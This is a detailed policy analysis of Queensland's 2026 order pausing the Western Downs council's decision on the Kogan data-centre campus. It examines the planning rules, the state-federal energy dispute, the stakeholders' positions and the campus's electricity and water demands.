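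Much of this criticism does not apply to the November order, which leaves the decision with the council and preserves appeal rights. However, a direction requires less consultation than a call-in. Bleijie would have to invite submitters' views before calling in the application, but he could stop it for 60 business days without asking them.

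## The state government's case for pausing the decision

The Queensland government argues that it wants data centres but has not finished writing the rules for judging them. The Queenslander reports that after the November order, Bleijie said the state was "open for business" and wanted the investment and jobs that new data centres could bring. The 60 business days should give him time to put the rules in place before anyone decides on the largest data centre yet proposed in Australia.

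### The September welcome and the November pause

Ten weeks earlier, the government had seemed more willing to proceed. When Premier Crisafulli announced Anthropic's lease in parliament on 16 September, he expected the park to open in 2027. The next day, AAP reported in *Boom or bust?* (The Queenslander, 2026) that the state government and the council wanted to go "full steam ahead", while local farmers worried about being left behind.

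The two positions are partly compatible. Crisafulli was welcoming a lease, which gave the project no planning approval, and a government can want an investment and still want to set its terms. His 2027 opening date for the first building is harder to explain, because it could be met only if the council decided quickly and nobody held up the result. So in September he seems either to have expected the new rules to be ready in time or not to have expected them to delay this project.

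The government already knew the rules were missing. On 26 August Bleijie told parliament that it was still developing "the right settings for managing these projects" under the Planning Act, according to Queensland Parliament's *Record of Proceedings* (2026). By late November several hundred people had lodged submissions and the council was close to a decision. Those two changes probably explain the timing of the order better than the rules do, since the rules had been unfinished all along. The argument about the rules may still be a good one, even if the government took it up late and under pressure.

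In his November statement, Bleijie also said that data centres in general should not be "in people's backyards", and should help lower power prices and protect the state's water and "data sovereignty". Of these subjects, AAP reports only power and water as being in the order itself, so the list is closer to a policy for the whole industry than to a set of doubts about Kogan.

Of the four aims, the Digital Park comes closest to meeting the one on location, because its site is in a special industry area away from houses. The aim on prices is the most demanding. A large new customer could leave everyone else's bills unchanged and still fail it, and Bleijie did not explain how a developer would show that its project lowers prices. Councils have little influence over power prices, so the state will probably have to apply any such test itself.

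Data sovereignty usually means keeping data under the laws and control of the country it comes from. It is an awkward subject for a planning decision, which is about land use. American law can require an American company such as Anthropic to hand over data it holds abroad, so building a data centre in Queensland does not determine who can access its data. Bleijie would probably need something other than planning rules to achieve data sovereignty.

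### The planned data-centre rules

Most public information about the new rules comes from Reuters. According to Constantin's account of the Reuters story, the government is finishing a planning framework for weighing a data centre's effects on electricity, water and local communities. It is also finalising rules that would move approvals from regional councils to the state and require developers to show community support. The framework and the rules could be parts of one package or two separate ones.

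Constantin gives no thresholds for electricity or water, and no size above which the state would take over from a council. She also doesn't mention the legal form of the rules, a start date or, most important for the Digital Park, any terms for applications already lodged.

"Community support" could mean a signed agreement with the elected council, which a developer could prove fairly easily. It could also mean support in a survey or vote of residents, which would be much harder to show, and perhaps impossible at Kogan, where Reuters describes local residents as overwhelmingly opposed.

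The government may not need a new Act. Queensland Parliament's *State Development and Public Works Organisation (Critical Minerals) and Other Legislation Amendment* (2026) refers to section 106T of the Planning Act, under which the government prescribes the kinds of development that need a social impact assessment. If that section is broad enough to cover data centres, the government could add them by regulation. The Planning Regulation also determines which body assesses each kind of application. Sixty business days would be very short for drafting, debating and passing a bill, but might be enough to amend a regulation.

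The state might instead use the State Planning Policy, which sets out the interests that councils must reflect in their planning schemes. Queensland Government (2026) invited comments on a new draft until 26 October. But the policy works largely through those schemes, so it would be an odd way to take decisions away from councils.

### The model: wind, solar and batteries

Bleijie told parliament in August that the government would develop the settings for data centres "like we did with other renewable energy projects". The likely model is therefore the regime that began with wind and solar farms in July 2025 and expanded to large batteries in December 2025.

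After completing the social impact assessment and signing the community benefit agreement, a developer lodges its application with the State Assessment and Referral Agency (SARA), which assesses and decides it for the state government. The projects are impact assessable.

The thresholds are low enough to cover every wind farm, solar farms of 1 megawatt or more, and batteries of 50 megawatts or more, according to McCredie and Meurling's *Queensland strategic projects Bill passes, excludes renewables and data centres* (2026), written for the law firm Allens. The Digital Park would have a computing load of 1,440 megawatts, but its developer did not have to complete either step.

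That comparison is probably the government's best argument. If a small solar farm has to study its effects on the community and agree on benefits with the council, it is hard to explain why a A$32 billion campus with a village for 1,500 workers does not. (Someone who thinks the regime is too heavy for a small solar farm could of course draw the opposite conclusion.)

| | Large wind, solar and battery projects | Data centres in November 2026 | Data centres under the planned rules, as reported |
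|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | SARA | Generally the local council | The state |
| Social impact assessment | Before lodging | Not required | Not reported, though the framework covers community effects |
| Agreement or support | Community benefit agreement with the council, before lodging | Not required | Proof of community support, in a form not reported |
| Public comment and submitter appeals | Yes | Usually, depending on the zoning | Not reported |

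If the government copies this model, Western Downs Regional Council would no longer decide applications for future data centres, but it would have a stronger bargaining position because a developer would ordinarily need it to sign an agreement before lodging an application. At present, the developer does not have to offer the council an agreement. The change would also affect residents much less than a call-in, because submitters could still appeal SARA's decision to the Planning and Environment Court if data centres remained impact assessable.

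The model fits a new project better than one already under way. WDDP lodged its application in August, so it can no longer complete a study first. The government would have to exempt the project, write special terms for it or make the developer start again.

Renew Economy's *Industry braces for more shocks in Queensland* reports that Bleijie has intervened in two live renewable projects, the 700-megawatt Marmadua Energy Park, also in the Western Downs, and the 1.32-gigawatt Middle Creek Energy Hub. Both developers had to answer a long series of questions. One project owner, Cubico, received a letter asking about completed voluntary benefit agreements. Requesting information is milder than imposing a new legal test, but it would have given the developers a fair idea of what the minister wanted.

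### The fast track that parliament closed

In August 2026 the government also gave up one way of speeding up the Digital Park. Its critical minerals bill, introduced on 2 June, created a category called State strategic projects. The minister can give a project this status if he considers it critical or essential to the state, or likely to contribute significantly to the government's objectives. A declaration gives the government further powers but does not approve the project. These powers include advising other decision-makers on an approval, compulsorily acquiring land and, through a "modification order", changing how other Queensland laws apply to the project.

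As introduced, the bill did not exclude data centres. Gadens told developers on 25 August that nothing in it expressly prevented a data centre from becoming a State strategic project, and that this status would reduce the risk of third-party legal challenges. The next day Bleijie moved amendments to exclude data centres, and parliament passed the bill that night.

The exclusion covers a data centre operated for research and development, for a commercial purpose or for any purpose the government later prescribes. McCredie and Meurling explain that a data centre here means a building or structure used "wholly or mainly" for computing, data storage or networking. A factory with its own computer room could therefore still qualify, but the Digital Park could not because it is a commercial project whose main purpose is computing.

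Bleijie told parliament that the amendment would show the community that the government was taking "the challenge posed by data centres seriously". The Queensland Government's press release *New laws supercharge Queensland’s critical minerals future* (2026) lists the exclusion among changes meant to give local communities certainty. The government also excluded renewable projects, so that nobody could use the new powers to get around the community benefit regime. Cameron Dick, Labor's deputy opposition leader, complained that the government had rushed the amendments in without proper public consultation.

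Earlier in the same debate, Bleijie had defended modification orders as a way to help innovative projects when "the statute book has not caught up with them", which fairly describes the Digital Park's position. By excluding data centres from these orders, the government chose to write general rules for them instead of adjusting the law for one project at a time. That choice makes its wish to finish the rules before deciding on the Digital Park more coherent. The exclusion also left the Planning Act as the main route for the project, though the Coordinator-General could still in theory declare it a coordinated project, since the amendment does not affect that power.

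### The dispute with the federal government

Queensland is writing its data centre rules while the federal government prepares its own. By late July, the federal government had proposed that data centres add as much power to the grid as they use. Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed most of the measures, according to *Queensland and NT reject Australia's data centre energy rules* (Stan, 2026).

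The New Daily's *State to defy federal govt on rules for data centres* (2026) describes a stricter version from late August, under which developers would have to add more renewable energy than they take out. They would also have to minimise water use, stay away from homes, schools and prime agricultural land, and avoid sites that could be used for housing.

Bleijie's aims on location and water overlap with much of this. The disagreement is mainly about energy. Chris Bowen, the federal energy minister, wanted the new supply to be renewable. Bleijie called him "Bowen the bully" in parliament on 26 August and said Queensland would base its data-centre policy on its own Energy Roadmap, which he summarised as coal for longer, smaller pumped hydro projects and renewable energy. This suggests that the electricity test in the state's framework will not require renewable power.

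Crisafulli missed that sitting because he was at national cabinet, where the prime minister meets state and territory leaders. MacroBusiness' *QLD at war with Feds over data centres* (2026), citing The Australian, had reported that he would propose an alternative framework there. It is unclear whether that is the framework Bleijie now wants time to finish.

The leaders reached a national agreement in August, but it did not end the argument over renewable energy. In *Albanese and Bowen rolled over renewables-only data centre plan*, the federal opposition politician Dan Tehan declared victory for Queensland and wrote that the state could now take a "technology-neutral approach". This was at best premature, because in late October AAP reported in *Don't scare off data centre investment* (The Queenslander, 2026) that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still wanted nationwide rules under which new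 data centres would add more renewable energy to the grid than they take out. The federal standards are due to become law in early 2027.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules* that the federal government planned to legislate even if Queensland refused, which raises constitutional questions. A valid federal law overrides an inconsistent state law, but the federal parliament can legislate only on the subjects the constitution gives it, and land-use planning is not one of them. The federal government could probably defend an energy standard for companies more easily than a ban on particular sites.

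Satisfying Queensland may therefore not be enough for Zerra. Gadens argues that because the state has no energy standards of its own, the federal requirement is in effect the main legal constraint on how a Queensland data centre gets its electricity. Hannam (2026), in *Bowen test*, presents the Western Downs campus as a test of whether Bowen will stick to his renewables rule. The freeze will end at about the time the federal standards are due, and Queensland would be better placed to resist them if it already had its own. The government therefore has a reason, largely unrelated to Kogan, to finish its framework quickly.

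### Whether unfinished rules justify the pause

Gadens, which advises developers and has no obvious interest in exaggerating the gap in Queensland's rules, points out that the state has no category for data centres and lacks the detailed energy and water requirements that New South Wales has. An approval would be hard to revisit once better rules arrived, because it attaches to the land and generally survives later changes to planning law. On this view, a delay of about three months is worth accepting to avoid a mistake that could last for decades.

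Even without state standards, the council can consider electricity and water, and it can refuse the project or attach conditions. Bleijie could also have directed it to impose particular conditions, or called in the application after its decision. He therefore cannot convincingly argue that only a freeze would have prevented a badly regulated approval. It is more reasonable to argue that without agreed standards neither he nor the council would know what conditions to set, and that a freeze is gentler than a call-in because people keep their right to appeal.

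The bigger difficulty is whether the new rules will apply to applications already lodged. If they do not, the council will decide in 2027 under the same rules that applied in November 2026, and the wait will have achieved little. If they do, WDDP will have prepared its application and gone through public notification under one set of rules, but the decision will be made under another, possibly by a different body.

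Under section 45 of the Planning Act, a council assesses an application against the planning instruments in force when the applicant properly made it, but may give whatever weight it thinks appropriate to a new instrument that takes effect before it decides. The council could therefore take account of new state standards on electricity or water without being bound by them, which would support the government's case for a pause. Section 45 would not be enough to transfer the decision to SARA, or to require a community benefit agreement from a developer that has already lodged its application. The government would need express terms for either.

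How unfair a rule change would be depends partly on what each company could have known. WDDP lodged its application on 16 August, ten days before Bleijie told parliament that new settings were coming. Anthropic signed its lease three weeks after that speech, so it could have foreseen that the rules might change, though the premier's welcome may have somewhat reassured it.

The government's delay is a stronger objection to its case. Bleijie could have frozen the application in late August, when he first described the rules as unfinished. The developer would then have spent less on a process that might change, and residents could have waited to see the new rules before commenting. Instead he let public notification finish. If the new framework requires different studies, several hundred people will have written submissions on an application that no longer contains all the relevant information.

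The wind-farm freeze of January 2025 only partly supports the government's case. Bleijie gave a similar reason then, and Renew Economy quotes him as saying that renewable energy, agriculture and mining projects should all face the same rigorous approvals process, including community consultation. He has been consistent in pausing live applications while he changes the rules. But he justified the wind-farm freeze by the need for better rules, and not all of them were in place when he told officials to decide the Bungaban application in March 2025. The requirement for community benefit agreements began four months later.

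Industry mainly objects to the uncertainty. In October the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, told a federal inquiry that without clear and nationally consistent rules, investment in data centres and AI would go to other countries. It argued that developers already consult communities early and give them clear information about energy, water, traffic and noise. It wanted existing state and council processes to continue, with a "single front-door process" to coordinate them.

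The Business Council was objecting to extra federal processes a month before the November order, so it was not criticising Bleijie. Its argument still applies to a freeze on a live project, because a developer cannot easily plan around unpublished rules. But a state-run system under SARA might provide much of the coordination the council asked for, so the government and the industry may be closer on this point than the dispute over the pause suggests.

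The government can also reply that weak rules are a risk to investors. The same AAP story reports that shares in the data-centre operator NextDC fell by more than 40 per cent after Jemena, an energy network company, paused work on power lines for NextDC's main Melbourne site because of community opposition. In September the property company Goodman abandoned a A$1.2 billion data centre in Sydney after local opposition, according to Constantin. These cases do not prove that better planning rules would have won residents over, but they cast doubt on the Business Council's assurance that developers already consult well enough.

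A published framework with a clear test of community support could reduce that risk for the next developer. It would help Zerra less, because Zerra chose its site and designed its campus before the test existed. Zerra and Anthropic's joint statement welcomed the pause and did not raise this objection, though a developer has good reason not to criticise a government while waiting for its decision.

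## What residents, the council and the developers want

A residents' group, the local mayor and the two companies behind the project all welcomed the November order, according to a story in The Queenslander on 1 December. Their agreement is limited, because a pause leaves every outcome open, so people who want to stop the campus and people who want to build it can both hope to gain from it.

### The residents' case

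Angela Prenzler, of the group Western Downs Says Pause, said the campus would be one of the biggest industrial projects in Australia's history and that there was "no current specific legislation at any level of government" to prevent or mitigate its effects. She is right that neither Queensland nor the federal government has rules specific to data centres in force yet, but the council can still refuse the project under general planning law. Her argument is stronger on mitigation, because the council would have to set its own limits on power and water and defend them against a well-funded applicant.

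Information Age's *Councils push for data centre pause amid 'significant concerns'* (2026) reports that several local governments in other states told a Senate inquiry in September that they wanted a moratorium until the national standards take effect. Their main reason, like Prenzler's, was that governments should write the rules before anyone approves more projects. Some of their complaints do not apply to Kogan. Rochelle Flood, the deputy mayor of Lane Cove in Sydney, was worried about a proposed data centre 16 metres from the nearest home and 160 metres from a primary school, whereas the Kogan site is in an area for heavy industry.

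On 5 December, protesters in Sydney called for a nationwide pause on data centre approvals and promised to take their campaign national, according to The Queenslander's *Community demands moratorium on data centre approvals* (2026). A national movement may help the Western Downs groups get attention, but it could also make the dispute harder to settle, because changes to one campus would not satisfy people who object to the industry's growth.

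Liza Balmain, a farmer who speaks for Save our Darling Downs, told AAP in September that nobody had explained exactly where the water would come from or how the developer would power the site. She expected both the data centre and the people it would bring to the district to need water. Zerra's plan to cool the computers with air would help only with the data centre's demand.

Balmain also thought that five good seasons had made people complacent about drought, just as an El Niño, the Pacific weather pattern that often brings dry conditions to eastern Australia, was taking hold. She thought people would have been more willing to "put the brakes on" in 2019, during the last severe drought. The district was already dry by October. In Whiteman (2026), *Anthropic taps a deep well of distrust as it eyes its Australian AI debut*, a CNN report from Dalby, the mayor drives out to the site in the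 first rain for months.

She also complained that everything depended on "assurances from the premier and the council". Enforceable conditions on an approval would partly address that complaint in a way that further assurances would not.

Residents have also raised concerns about power costs, construction noise, traffic and pressure on housing, according to EconoTimes. A council can deal with noise and traffic fairly easily through planning conditions. Housing is harder because, although the workers' village should meet most of the demand during construction, permanent staff will need homes afterwards.

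The Climate Council, a national advocacy group, objects to the emissions from generating the campus's electricity. Howland reports that the group ranked the Digital Park as the most polluting data centre proposal in Australia. Because this objection depends almost entirely on where the electricity comes from, a better water plan or a quieter building site would not address it.

### Refusal, delay or conditions

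It is hard to say how many opponents want the council to refuse the project and how many would accept it later or with changes. The group Western Downs Says Pause asks for a pause in its name, and Prenzler's argument about missing legislation implies that a decision could follow once the legislation exists. But AAP describes the petition she cited as "opposing the data centre". In her September remarks, Balmain asked for answers but did not call for a refusal. The group probably has supporters of both kinds, as most such campaigns do.

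The published counts of submissions combine objections with requests for delay, so they don't show how many people wanted each. 凤凰网, retelling Reuters, adds that people who asked for a delay wanted the developer to resolve certain environmental problems first. Zerra could start improving its plans immediately to meet that request, but it cannot meet Prenzler's, which is for governments to write laws. As reported, the November order doesn't require anything of the developer, so it may do little for these submitters.

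Strict conditions might satisfy many of the people who want delay, but would not satisfy anyone who opposes having the campus there at all.

### The submissions and the petition

Two counts of the submissions are in circulation.

| | Reported 20 November | Reported 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 598 | 627 |
| Objecting or seeking delay | 595 | 625 |
| In support | 2 | Not reported |
| Neutral | 1 | Not reported |
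| Who counted | Lock the Gate | Not reported |

EconoTimes published the breakdown of the first count without saying who made it. Sean attributes the total to Lock the Gate, an alliance of farmers and environmentalists that grew out of campaigns against coal and gas projects. The coverage mentions Lock the Gate mainly as the source of that total. The group's interest in the campus may be related to gas, since Howland reports that Zerra has not ruled out building a gas-fired generator there.

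Howland gives the second count. She calls the submissions "council submissions", which could suggest that the number came from the council, but she does not say so. None of the reports cites a tally by the council, although it received the submissions and has to decide which of them are valid.

The total rose by 29 between the two counts, but the number objecting or seeking delay rose by 30, so at least one submission must have changed category or dropped out. The extra submissions may have reached the council before the 11 November deadline and taken time to appear, or they may have been late. Late submissions carry no right of appeal, so the timing could matter to the people who wrote them. It hardly affects the overall picture of opinion, because more than 99 per cent of submissions were critical in both counts. Lock the Gate is not a neutral counter, but a few doubtful classifications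 would still leave almost all submissions critical.

The figure may not reflect opinion across the district. Western Downs Regional Council's *Inquiry into Regional Planning Interests (Condamine Alluvium) and Other Legislation Amendment Bill* (2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee, puts the population at about 35,000. Even if every submission came from a different resident, fewer than 2 per cent of residents wrote in, and the council accepts submissions from anyone, wherever they live. People also have more reason to write against a project than for it. A valid submission takes some work, too, since each person has to sign it and set out the facts behind their grounds, according to Western Downs Regional Council's *Making a Public Submission for a Planning Application*.

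The 625 critical submissions show that several hundred people, or close to that, cared enough to write out their reasons, but not that 99 per cent of the district opposes the campus. The fact that only two submissions supported it is perhaps more informative, because one might have expected a project that promises well over a thousand permanent jobs to draw letters from local businesses, contractors and job seekers. Many residents may still be mildly in favour without having told the council.

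The petition gathered almost 25,000 signatures between August and the end of November, equal to about 70 per cent of the region's population, including children. Nearly every adult in the region would have had to sign for all the signatures to be local, so many signatories probably live elsewhere. AAP does not report where they live or how the organisers checked the names. The petition is good evidence that opposition has spread well beyond Kogan, but a weak guide to what people in Dalby think. A survey of randomly chosen residents would be more reliable.

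Neither number binds the council. According to its guide for residents, the council needs to understand the reasons behind a submission, and one well-supported objection about a road or a bore can count for more in the assessment than a hundred that only state opposition. Signing a petition does not by itself make someone a submitter with a right of appeal. The petition's influence is political, and Prenzler used it to call on the state government to listen to locals.

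### The council

Mayor Andrew Smith backed the pause on 1 December, saying the community deserved confidence "that the right questions have been asked" and that everyone properly understood the potential impacts before a decision was made. He did not say which questions remained open or why the council could not have asked them itself.

Smith had sounded keener in The Queenslander's report of 17 September, where he was excited about what the campus could do for Dalby. He said construction alone could create more than 2,000 jobs, and that the council was "being told" to expect 1,000 or more permanent ones, which he called "massive, for our region". Both figures differ from the 1,500 and 1,400 in the applicant's economic assessment. Smith may have included indirect jobs in the first, but the discrepancies are a reason not to rely on any of these numbers.

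Even then, he stressed that the project still needed approval and said the council could not approve or refuse it based on the number of jobs. His position therefore changed less between September and December than it appears. He liked the project without committing the council to it, and he still has not opposed it.

The pause has some advantages for the mayor. His small rural council was about to rule on a project that would affect the whole state's electricity, after hundreds of critical submissions and after the premier had already welcomed the tenant. Waiting lets state officials share the technical work and perhaps the blame. It also helps the mayor show that he has an open mind about a project he has publicly praised. These are guesses at his motives, but they fit his statement better than a sudden change of mind would.

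The council has more to lose if the state goes further and calls in the application, taking the decision away from it. The council would no longer choose the conditions on roads, noise or the workers' village, though its residents would live with the results. It would also lose most of its influence over the developer, because no community benefit agreement is in place and its main bargaining strength is that WDDP needs its approval. Nothing would replace that influence unless the minister chose to require an agreement.

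A council that does not make the decision can argue its case like any other objector, but it has little to bargain with. Lane Cove gives some idea of what that is like. Its council formally objected in April to a data centre that the property company Goodman had proposed there. In September, Flood told senators that Goodman had refused to engage meaningfully with the community. Goodman said it had consulted people directly and held "intensive" discussions.

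In the statement, Smith supports the pause but does not ask for a call-in. Western Downs accepted a moratorium that the state had already ordered and, unlike the councils at the Senate inquiry, does not appear to have asked for one.

### Zerra DC and Anthropic

Zerra and Anthropic said in their joint statement that they were confident they would keep working with the state and the council. They called the Western Downs one of the best places in Australia to build AI infrastructure and promised "skilled, long-term careers for the next generation close to home".

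The case for the location is mainly about electricity. w.media describes the aim as moving AI computing away from Sydney and Melbourne to the places that generate the power. The property news site The Urban Developer notes that the site is next to the coal-fired Kogan Creek Power Station. Zerra says on its website that air cooling will remove the need for the evaporative cooling that many data centres use, and that it would prefer to use harvested rainwater, supplemented by recycled water and an existing dam. A remote industrial site near power lines avoids most of the conflicts with neighbours that stopped projects in the cities, but leaves open whether the district has water to spare in a drought and how a very large new customer would affect everyone else's power supply.

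The statement on careers is harder to assess. The campus would certainly need permanent staff, but whether they come from Dalby depends on who trains them and whom the operators hire. So far nothing obliges Zerra or Anthropic to favour local people, whereas wind and solar developers now have to negotiate promises of this kind with the council.

Some of the companies' other commitments are known only from unnamed people with knowledge of the deal, who spoke to Reuters in September. 李's *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力？*, a retelling for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Zerra would arrange contracts for renewable power and pay for the grid connection without passing the cost on to existing customers. It also reports that Anthropic would use the campus mostly for inference (answering users' requests with finished models) rather than for training new ones. If Zerra intends to do these things,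 conditions requiring them should be little extra burden, so residents who distrust assurances would have good reason to ask for such conditions.

The same people expected the campus to start in phases from 2027, but the pause prevents the council from voting until after the first weeks of that year.

The lease is also still subject to conditions, and 李 reports that approval is needed from the Foreign Investment Review Board, the federal body that examines foreign purchases and leases. Planning approval is very probably one of the lease's conditions, since a tenant would not normally commit to a building that the developer has no permission to build. If so, the delay is a bigger risk for Zerra than for Anthropic, because Zerra cannot easily move its site, while Anthropic could look for computing capacity elsewhere.

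The companies may have had a legal reason to welcome the order. An approval in December, before the state had any data-centre rules, would have been open to challenge in court. An approval granted after a state review and under published standards should be easier to defend, provided the project can meet those standards.

### Where the parties disagree

Only the companies have a settled public position on whether the campus should be approved at all. Smith would probably like to be able to support it. The residents' groups have so far been able to leave the question open, because "not yet" is a position shared by people who oppose the campus outright and people who object only to how it is being done. That will get harder if the state publishes its rules and the project meets them. Prenzler would then have the specific rules she said were missing, and would have to say whether they were good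 enough.

The parties are closest to agreement on conditions. Residents, the council, the companies and Bleijie all accept that power and water need attention, and Zerra has already described plans for both. The parties disagree about how much should be binding and who pays if the plans prove wrong.

The question of who should decide is more awkward, especially for residents. Prenzler has asked the state government for help, and people who heard the mayor's enthusiasm in September may well prefer that the state decide. But a call-in would end submitters' right of appeal, so residents who want the state to step in could be left with almost no way to challenge its decision. That would benefit the companies, although they say they are happy to work with both levels of government.

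They disagree most about timing. Anthropic wants to be using the first building in 2027. Smith said before the order that the council had no deadline, and Prenzler's argument implies waiting until the laws exist, however long that takes. Commercial leases with conditions often set a date for meeting them. If this one does, a long enough delay could end the deal even if nobody refuses the application, so opponents who want no campus at all would have little reason to push for a quick decision.

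## The dispute over electricity and water

The two concerns reported from the November order are about electricity and water. The electricity concern is well founded if Zerra builds the whole campus, although the published figures range from 1.44 to 3.24 gigawatts and describe different things. According to the application's forecast, the campus would use very little water once the computers are running and far more during construction.

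### What the power figures measure

The lowest figure, 1.44 gigawatts, is the computing load of the four proposed buildings, excluding cooling and electrical losses. The federal referral also uses this figure, according to Sean.

HDR's design for six buildings has a computing load of 2.16 gigawatts and a total demand of 3.24 gigavolt-amperes, according to w.media. HDR therefore adds 50% to the computing load for everything other than the computers. Gigavolt-amperes measure the capacity that cables and transformers need, and the power actually used, in gigawatts, is the same or somewhat lower. Howland gives the total as 3.24 gigawatts and treats it as the maximum demand of the proposed campus. Climate Council's *Seizing the opportunity to do data centres right* also uses "up to 3.24GW", more than three times the demand of the Tomago aluminium smelter in New South Wales. Both figures are for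 six buildings, but WDDP has applied for four.

If HDR's allowance also holds for four buildings, their total demand is 2.16 gigavolt-amperes, which coincidentally matches the 2.16 gigawatts that MacroBusiness gives for four halls. The first stage fits this pattern, with a 360-megawatt building and a 540-megavolt-ampere substation. RenewMap's *Data centre projects in Queensland* lists that building at 540 megawatts. So the MacroBusiness figure is wrong as a computing load, but may be about right for everything on the site.

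MacroBusiness also reports that the campus could use 47 gigawatt-hours a day. The computers alone, running at full load all day, would use 34.6 gigawatt-hours. The higher figure is equivalent to an average draw of 1.96 gigawatts, 36 per cent more than the computing load, which is believable for four air-cooled buildings in a hot district. It is better read as a high estimate than as a forecast, because it depends on the computers being nearly always busy.

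| Power | What it measures | Energy per day if constant | Share of Queensland's current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 GW | Computers in the first building | 8.6 GWh | 5% |
| 1.44 GW | Computers in four buildings | 34.6 GWh | 20% |
| 1.96 GW | Average draw implied by the 47 GWh figure | 47 GWh | 28% |
| 2.16 GW | Computers in six buildings, or probably the whole site with four | 51.8 GWh | 30% |
| 3.24 GW | The whole site with six buildings | 77.8 GWh | 46% |

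### A fifth or a quarter of the state's electricity

The shares in the table use MacroBusiness's figure of about 170 gigawatt-hours a day for Queensland, which makes its own claim of "about a quarter" slightly low. The analysts cited by Hannam in September said the campus could take as much as a fifth of the state's grid, which matches the share for the computing load alone. It also roughly matches the share for the full 47 gigawatt-hours, which is 22 per cent if the campus's use is added to the state total.

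The 170 gigawatt-hour figure is a round number from one outlet, and a state assessment should replace it with market data. If the figure includes the solar power that households make and use themselves, the campus would take a larger share of the electricity the grid delivers than it would of the 170 gigawatt-hours.

MacroBusiness's equivalent of 1.5 million average households is much too low. Sunshine Coast News gives a benchmark of 5,024 kilowatt-hours a year for a home on the Energex network in south-east Queensland. At that rate, 47 gigawatt-hours a day would supply about 3.4 million homes, which is more homes than Queensland has.

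All of this applies to the finished campus. The first building's computers would use about 5 per cent as much electricity as the state currently consumes, and the whole building perhaps 7 per cent. Even that building would be far larger than the largest operating Queensland data centre on RenewMap's list, which has a capacity of 12 megawatts.

The first building has a tenant, so it is more likely to go ahead than the other three. Oxford Economics' *Estimating data centre phantom demand*, written for the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), estimates that six in every seven megawatts of data centre connection requests will never turn into demand on the grid. An approval could deal with this uncertainty by letting each later building start only when enough new power is available for it.

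### Where the power would come from

The application describes the grid connection in more detail than the source of the electricity. WDDP would build its own switching stations at 275 and 330 kilovolts, the two voltages at the Braemar substation, and send the power underground to the buildings. According to w.media, WDDP proposes a "phased" plan to combine electricity from nearby generators with capacity on the transmission network. The reports do not name the generators or give the shares of electricity that would come from gas, coal, wind or solar.

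PlanningAlerts' *1933 Dalby-Kogan Road Kogan QLD* lists a separate application at the same address for "Major Electricity Infrastructure". In Queensland planning law that term generally covers transmission and supply networks, so the application is more likely to be for a substation or switching station than for a power plant.

Zerra has not ruled out an on-site gas plant, which would probably need its own approval because none of the three uses in the main application is a power station.

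| Source | Prices | Reliability | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing generators on the grid | Rise, because expensive generators run more often | Less spare capacity at the evening peak | High while coal supplies much of the power |
| New wind and solar farms | Smaller rise, if they open in time | Need storage or gas on still nights | Low |
| Batteries | Can reduce evening prices | Cover short gaps | Depend on the power that charges them |
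| On-site gas | Less pressure on power prices, more on gas prices | Campus depends less on the grid | Lower than coal, but could last for decades |

Renewable supply on this scale would be a very large project. *Plans unveiled for gigawatt-scale data centre* (Williamson, 2026) describes a 1-gigawatt centre in the remote Kimberley region of Western Australia that would have more than 6.7 gigawatts of wind and solar, plus gas and batteries. Kogan would need less for its size because it can draw on a large grid at night. Even so, generating 47 gigawatt-hours a day would take roughly 6.5 gigawatts of wind and solar if the farms produce about 30 per cent of their maximum output on average. Any wind or solar farms built in Queensland would first have to go through the state's community-benefit regime, so they may well open later than the first data hall.

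The federal rules may allow some use of fossil fuels. *Data Centre Renewable Rules Face Fresh State-Federal Clash* (Lau, 2026) reports that Bowen would accept gas instead of batteries as backup for renewables, and would let state-owned fossil-fuel generators apply to be the main source of power. The state-owned company CS Energy owns Kogan Creek, the coal-fired station next to the site, so the station could in principle apply.

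### Prices

Objectors fear that other customers will pay for the campus through higher bills. As *How exactly do data centres affect electricity prices?* explains, a large new customer can raise prices by requiring more generating capacity. Until somebody builds that capacity, more expensive generators have to run more often, and they set the wholesale price for everyone. New power lines can also add to bills if the network company spreads their cost across all customers.

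Climate Council's *Queensland Government would raise power prices and pollution with data centre gamble* puts the rise in Queensland's wholesale electricity prices at 14 per cent by 2035 if data centres do not have to bring new renewable power. Bills would rise by less, since wholesale power is only part of a bill. The paper also gives increases of up to 26 per cent for New South Wales and 23 per cent for Victoria. Both of those figures appear in CEFC's *Data centre boom to reshape Australia's energy future*, which presents modelling by the consultancy Baringa for the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a federal investment body. The two sources very probably share that modelling, so they count as one estimate.

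That estimate is for the whole industry and could be too low for Queensland. CEFC's *Getting the balance right* forecasts that most new centres will be in Sydney and Melbourne, and that national operating capacity will reach only 2.2 to 3.2 gigawatts by 2035. A full Kogan campus drawing 1.96 gigawatts would equal 60 to 90 per cent of that national capacity. The Climate Council also says AEMO now forecasts faster growth than the model assumed.

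CEFC reports from the same modelling that 3.2 gigawatts of new renewables and 1.9 gigawatts of batteries would contain the price rises. Hannam (2026), in *Cost to data centres of BYO renewables is "negligible"*, describes two newer studies which found that requiring developers to supply their own renewables would add only marginally to their costs, while household bills would rise by A$3 billion without the requirement. Edis (2026), in *The Queensland LNP plan for coal-powered data centres*, warns that each new coal power station would cost the public A$20 billion. That cost would apply only if the state built new stations, whereas Bleijie has spoken of running existing ones for longer.

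The Grattan Institute, a policy think tank, argues that Australia would be short of generation and power lines even if data centres went elsewhere. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the shortage entirely on data centres, but the shortage is also a reason to be careful about adding a customer that could use more than a quarter as much electricity as all of Queensland does now.

Zerra has reportedly responded that it would arrange renewable contracts and pay for its own grid connection. Anthropic has principles against passing its electricity costs on to the public. The contracts would help most if they paid for new wind and solar farms, because buying the output of an existing farm leaves less for everyone else. Paying for the connection may not cover upgrades further along the network.

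The campus could help lower prices, as Bleijie wants, if it paid more towards the network than it added in costs, or used solar power that generators would otherwise have to switch off. To judge whether it would, the state would need price modelling with and without each stage, the contracts, including the generators' names and opening dates, and a decision on who pays for the wider network.

### Reliability

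The risk to supply is greatest on hot evenings, when households use a lot of power, solar output has stopped and the campus's cooling demand is still high. Total daily electricity use cannot show whether the grid would cope. CEFC describes data centres' load as fairly flat through the day, which makes planning easier and can use spare renewable power at midday, but that load continues through the evening peak.

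*Could AI make your fridge explode?*, by the Australian law firm Hamilton Locke, points out that AI data centres' power use can be highly variable. A load can be steady from hour to hour and still jump within seconds when thousands of chips start or stop together. These jumps tend to be more common in training than in inference, so Anthropic's reported plan to use Kogan mostly for inference should make them less frequent.

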